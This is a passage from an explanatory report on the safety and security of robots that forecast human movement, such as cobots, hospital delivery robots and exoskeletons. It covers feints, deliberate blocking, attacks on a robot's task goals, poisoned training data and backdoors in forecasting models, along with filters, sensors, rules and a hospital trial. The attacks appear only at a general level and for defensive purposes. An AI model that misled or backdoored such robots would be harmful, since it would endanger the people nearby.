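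The attack works through the robot's task goals, not its forecasts. Even a perfect forecast of human movement would not have prevented the collisions on the real humanoid, because the obstacle didn't move. The collisions are still a reason not to assume that a safety filter will catch every problem a wrong forecast causes. A false forecast might also lead a planner to put the arm in a posture from which the filter can't recover, although nobody seems to have tested this.

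Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, expect everyday users to cause unsafe behaviour by accident, through requests that the designers never anticipated. A patient who really does want a glass of water could trigger the same failure without malice.

Bao and colleagues suggest refusing to add new tasks to a schedule, which would make the attack harder but the robot less useful. They also suggest filters that adapt their settings to the task and surroundings. They think only a filter that looks ahead and ensures that a safe command will always be available would remove the weakness. How to build such a filter is still an open problem.

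The reachable-set shield comes close to keeping a bench-mounted arm safe when its forecast is wrong, because it approves a movement only together with a checked stop. A humanoid is harder to protect because it may fall if it stops abruptly. Bao and colleagues warn that moving to a fixed recovery posture can also cause a fall or a collision. Stopping an exoskeleton's motors can be unsafe too, since a wearer in mid-step may need them to keep working.

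### Alternatives to a full stop

More caution reduces the risk of injury but makes the robot easier to stop. Under the 1.17 m stop zone rule, for example, the simulated arm covered less than 7% of its path, although nobody was trying to obstruct it. Forecasts that widen have the same drawback. A bystander who moves erratically near a delivery robot makes the robot's forecast spread out, which may leave the robot with no route classed as safe. Some people block robots for fun, so designers need to consider what the robot does when it can't continue as planned.

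Slowing down is usually a better first response than stopping. A slower arm needs less time to brake, so it can work closer to people. In the earlier separation example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needed a gap of 1.09 m. At half that speed, with equally strong brakes, it needs 0.69 m. If a worker leans in to 0.8 m, an arm that can slow to half speed can keep working, while one that runs only at full speed has to stop.

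SARA shield gains even more by permitting gentle contact, but that gain may not carry over to a ward, because the standard's contact limits are not meant for patients. For a robot that is not allowed to touch people, the closest comparison in the team's tests is the last-moment stop, at 59% of the path.

Rerouting works well when a person stays in the way, such as a nurse talking to a colleague in a corridor. It works less well when the person is moving, because finding a new route took up to 2 seconds in the digital-twin tests of Murugesan and colleagues, and the person may have moved again by then. Rerouting also lets people steer the robot, as in Colledanchise's example of thieves who use boxes to force a robot into an alley. A hospital could reduce this risk by allowing detours only along approved corridors and making the robot wait if none is free.

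Calling staff makes sense when slowing and rerouting have both failed. A person can see that a child is playing with the robot or that a patient can't step aside, but a distance sensor can't. Each call takes someone away from other work, though, and staff who answer many needless calls may start to ignore them. The robot could wait a fixed time before calling, and less time if it is carrying urgent medicines. This would also limit how long a prankster or a false forecast can hold up a delivery.

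Where the robot stops also matters. Sinha and colleagues explain that robot safety has traditionally meant avoiding a set of dangerous physical states, without regard to the wider situation. By that definition, a stationary delivery robot is safe even if it is blocking the way to a patient in cardiac arrest. A better fallback would be to pull over at the nearest clear stretch of wall, if the robot can get there safely.

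### Sensors that fail in different ways

None of these responses helps if the robot fails to detect a person. A second sensor can reduce that risk, but the effect depends on how the robot combines the two sensors' readings. Suppose each sensor misses a person 5% of the time, reports a person who isn't there 2% of the time, and fails independently of the other.

| Rule | Missed people | False alarms |
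|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 2% |
| Two sensors, stop if either detects someone | 0.25% | 4% |
| Three sensors, stop if at least two detect someone | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Using two sensors instead of one makes the robot much safer, but also easier to stop, since an attacker only has to fool one of them. With three sensors, the robot is both safer and harder to stop than with one, but it costs more.

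The calculation fails if the sensors share a weakness. Two cameras side by side will both lose sight of a worker behind a trolley, and darkness affects both. A camera and a laser scanner are less likely to fail together, because the scanner supplies its own light. Pressure mats or force sensors in the arm's joints could add a check that doesn't depend on a clear view, although a force sensor responds only after contact.

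Using different types of sensor doesn't protect against an intruder if all their data passes through the same computer. At least one sensor should therefore connect directly to the controller that stops the robot, as the laser scanners did in the production cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied. An intruder who deleted a worker from the camera data would then still have to defeat the scanner. But extra sensors don't help against a feint, because they would all correctly measure the same misleading movement.

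## Which security practices and rules apply to these robots?

Most security rules for these robots deal with unauthorised access to software and data. They would apply to an intruder who alters a cobot's pose data, but not to a worker who feints to mislead it. The EU's new machinery law could cover such feints because it also addresses predictable misuse, though only where someone could be hurt. The law did not yet apply in late 2026.

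The most important standards for cobots are ISO 10218:2025, which contains safety requirements for industrial robots, and IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. A buyer can demand compliance with either in a contract, although neither is a law. The relevant EU laws are the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023); the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which covers products that connect to a device or network; and the AI Act. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that can connect to the internet.

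In the table, "medical" exoskeletons are for therapy or disability, and "factory" exoskeletons support healthy workers. The last column is an interpretation of the texts.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Delivery robot | Cobot | Exoskeleton | Covers misleading movement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, voluntary | No | Yes | No | Not in its security clauses |
| IEC 62443 | Published, voluntary | By contract | Yes | By contract | No |
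| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Yes | Factory: yes; medical: in part | Probably, if it could injure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Yes | Yes | Factory only | No |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | From 2 August 2028 for products | Not directly | Not directly | Some medical ones | Possibly |
| US section 524B | In force since 2023 | Usually not | No | Medical only | No |

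### Standards for cobots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity, but only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety" (ISO, 2025). Part 1, for robot makers, has one clause on secure design, which is less than a page long, and another on what the instruction handbook must include. Neither Part 1 nor Part 2 covers a delivery robot on a hospital ward.

According to ELE Times, the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to the technical specification IEC TS 63074:2023, which relies on IEC 62443. The article's author, who seems to have helped draft the standard, wanted more emphasis on IEC 62443.

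IEC 62443 divides a system into zones and controls the connections between them. For a cobot, the cameras and the forecasting computer could form one zone, and the arm's controller another. The connection would carry only planned movements, so an intruder on the forecasting computer couldn't change the controller's safety settings. The standard also defines four levels of protection, ranging from protection against casual or accidental violations to protection against well-funded specialists. Neither the zones nor the levels help much against a worker who feints to mislead the forecast, because the worker doesn't need to cross from one zone to another.

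### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive, and machines already on the market under the old rules can stay on sale. Machinery specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories is exempt, which probably includes many of the prototypes in published experiments. Four of its requirements matter here:

- Makers must identify software and data that are critical to safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software.
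- Where the risks call for it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation.
- The design must take account of misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour".
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

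The wording of the clause about malicious attempts is not limited to computer attacks, so it could cover a bystander whose feint sends a robot towards somebody else. The clause about misuse could cover a worker who leans towards a robot arm to get a break from work. No authority has had to apply either clause yet, so this reading is untested. A prankster who only makes a delivery robot wait would usually fall outside both, because this law defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health.

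The rule about learning covers the case where a worker teaches an adaptive predictor to expect the hand to withdraw early. A maker could comply by letting the predictor adapt but keeping the safety layer independent of it. Poisoned training data is harder to fit under the rules. A backdoor planted this way is already in the model when the maker installs it, so evidence of later changes to the software won't reveal it.

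The regulation also requires an independent assessor for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is unclear from the regulation's definitions whether this includes a model that learns during development and then stays fixed. If Thumm and colleagues' 2026 cobot were sold commercially, this could determine whether the maker may certify it without an independent assessor, because the forecast affects when the arm must stop. A forecast used only for planning performs no safety function, so makers have a legal as well as a technical incentive to keep forecasts out of the safety layer.

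Machines must keep a record of software interventions and safety software versions for five years, and self-evolving machines must also keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. Both records exist only to prove compliance when a national authority asks, so a hospital that wants to investigate a near miss needs a contractual right to the logs.

### Connected products and medical devices

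Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, new products must also protect data against changes that the user hasn't authorised. Makers must provide security updates and a contact for reporting flaws. BobDaHacker complained that Pudu Robotics had no such contact. The Act doesn't cover feints, because they don't change any data.

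The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device regulation, which has its own, more general requirements for IT security. The Act therefore applies to a warehouse exoskeleton with a network connection but not to a therapy exoskeleton. It normally applies to delivery robots too, because carrying medicine doesn't make a robot a medical device.

In the United States, section 524B requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, provide updates, and list the devices' software components. The requirements cover therapy exoskeletons that can connect to the internet. They don't address genuine but misleading muscle signals.

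### The AI Act after the postponement

The AI Act comes closest to describing attacks on a robot's forecast of human movement. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses, and mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes.

However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new date for AI in products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though a separate rule applies to systems meant for public authorities. An amendment quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu also allows limits on the duties where product law already gives at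 least equal protection.

The same regulation took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission can now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), these must reflect the AI Act's main high-risk duties, so rules about poisoned data could eventually apply to cobots. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation.

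The AI Act will apply directly to some medical exoskeletons but not to delivery robots, even though any stranger can try to mislead a delivery robot with a fake movement. With an exoskeleton, any misleading movement usually comes from the authorised wearer.

### Practices that go beyond the rules

Makers and owners can do more than the law requires. Most of the evidence in the table below shows that a weakness exists, but not that the listed practice removes it.

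| Practice | Weakness it answers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for robots | Intruders who reach the robot through office computers or the internet | Expert judgement, prompted by disclosed flaws |
| Signed updates | A false update or a replaced forecasting model | Standard practice in computing |
| Authenticated sensor data | Poses altered, repeated or delayed on the way to the model | Follows from how the cryptography works |
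| Records of where training data came from | Poisoned recordings | Expert judgement; tests on recordings show the weakness |
| Trials with people told to mislead the robot | Feints and deliberate blocking | Some evidence from small trials with physical robots |
| Logs that allow a forecast to be reconstructed | Attacks that look like ordinary errors | Expert judgement |
| Limits on what users may request | Harmful instructions and unsafe combinations of tasks | Attacks shown in simulation and on a humanoid; the limits are untested |
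| Staff training | Accidental misuse and weakened safety settings | Expert judgement |

Authentication works by attaching a code to every frame of sensor data:

$$\text{code}=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{frame number},\ \text{time},\ \text{poses})$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, and *k* is a secret key shared by the tracking computer and the forecasting computer. If an intruder changes a wrist position by even a millimetre in transit, the code no longer matches and the robot rejects the frame. The frame number reveals missing or repeated frames, and the timestamp reveals delayed ones, provided the two clocks agree and the robot refuses old data. An intruder who controls the tracking computer can still attach valid codes to false poses, and the codes don't stop a radio attack on muscle signals.

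To reconstruct a forecast, an investigator needs the input, the exact version of the model and any random numbers it used. The input is small. For a cobot that tracks 13 joints 25 times a second, with four bytes per coordinate, a minute of one person's movement is about 234 kilobytes. To protect people's privacy, the robot could keep only the last minute of data and save it permanently only after an abrupt stop or when a person turns out to be far from their predicted position.

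Colledanchise groups his countermeasures into prevention, detection and mitigation. For prevention, he recommends ranking the robot's behaviours so that a protective one always overrides a user's request. In his example, stopping an overheated robot takes priority over recharging it, which takes priority over the user's task. Software could also check new user-defined behaviours for flaws before the robot runs them. He thinks users should not be able to see or change the protective behaviours. Hiding them may help little with a delivery robot, since people who work near such robots soon learn how they react.

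He also suggests limiting how often robots receive updates, because attackers could exploit them. The limit makes more sense for new forecasting models than for urgent security fixes.

For detection, he proposes separate monitoring software that raises an alarm if the robot hasn't reached its destination within a set time. He believes this could detect the thieves who use boxes to steer a robot into an alley. It would also detect a robot stuck behind pranksters, without determining whether anyone meant harm. But the thieves might finish before the time runs out.

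Colledanchise discusses two countermeasures but tested neither. The robot could plan its own recovery or call a human team. He warns that hoax calls could waste the team's time, and that recovery assumes the robot's actions are reversible. An exoskeleton can't undo a fall the way a delivery robot can back out of a corridor.

Elsayed's framework for assistive systems covers more of the network and data. It recommends extra identity checks for sensitive commands, encrypted communication, and processing data on the device where possible. For perception, it recommends redundant sensors, anomaly detection and training against attacks (adversarial training). Elsayed also recommends letting users and carers override abnormal behaviour. Elsayed did not test these recommendations, although others have tested adversarial training on recorded pedestrian paths. Elsayed also acknowledges that security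 must not make a device too hard to use for people with limited mobility. For example, a patient who can't type a code still needs to be able to stop the robot.

Staff training should cover what the robot can't predict and why nobody should raise its stopping threshold to get through a busy shift. Under the AI Act, organisations that use AI must already support their staff's understanding of it, but Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the Act doesn't require any particular level of understanding.

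### One hospital buys a delivery robot

Suppose that in spring 2027 an EU hospital buys a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards and forecasts where people will walk. The Machinery Regulation applies by then, but the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements don't start until December, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply directly. The hospital therefore has to put most of its security requirements into the contract.

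The buyer first asks suppliers whether a wrong forecast can delay the robot's emergency stop. It picks a robot whose laser scanner triggers the stop independently of the forecast. The contract also requires signed updates, a security contact, a list of training data sources and access to the logs.

The IT department puts the robot on a separate network. The robot can reach only its control server, the lifts and the supplier's update service, and nobody can reach the server from the open internet. These restrictions address a problem from the TUG case, in which Cynerio found hospitals whose robot servers were exposed online.

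The hospital then closes a corridor and asks staff to mislead the robot in six ways:

1. Walk towards one side of the corridor, then switch to the other.
2. Walk straight at the robot.
3. Block its path in pairs.
4. Step out of a doorway.
5. Approach from a side that its sensors cover poorly.
6. Start to cross with a walking frame, then stop.

No patients take part, and a foam dummy on wheels replaces the staff in the first runs. Each tactic gets 50 trials. If a robot passes all *n* trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

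$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 5.8% for 50 trials and 1.0% for all 300, so even a perfect score would leave considerable doubt about any single tactic. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, which is optimistic when the same few people repeat them. A visitor may also think of a tactic other than the six tested.

In this case, the robot comes too close in four of the 50 doorway trials. The supplier halves the robot's speed near doors, and the hospital repeats all 50 trials.

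Next, the hospital sets up Colledanchise's timer. A typical 240 m trip at 0.8 metres per second takes five minutes without stops. During a trial period on staff corridors, 99% of trips take less than nine minutes and 95% take less than seven. With 40 trips a day, a nine-minute alarm would cause a needless call every two or three days, and a seven-minute alarm two a day. The hospital chooses nine minutes for routine deliveries and seven for urgent ones, then opens the public corridors to the robot.

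Six months later, the supplier offers a new forecasting model trained on recordings from other hospitals. The hospital asks where the recordings came from and repeats some of the trials before accepting the model. The hospital installs security fixes sooner, after a brief check that the robot still stops properly.

A visitor then complains that the robot nearly hit her. According to the log, the robot measured her position correctly but predicted that she would wait. When the supplier runs the same measurements through an unaltered copy of the model, it gets the same forecast, so nobody seems to have altered the robot's copy. The laser scanner's separate record matches the tracked positions, so the measurements were probably genuine too. The remaining explanations are an ordinary error, a misleading movement or a backdoor already in the supplier's model, and the supplier can't tell which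 from the log alone.
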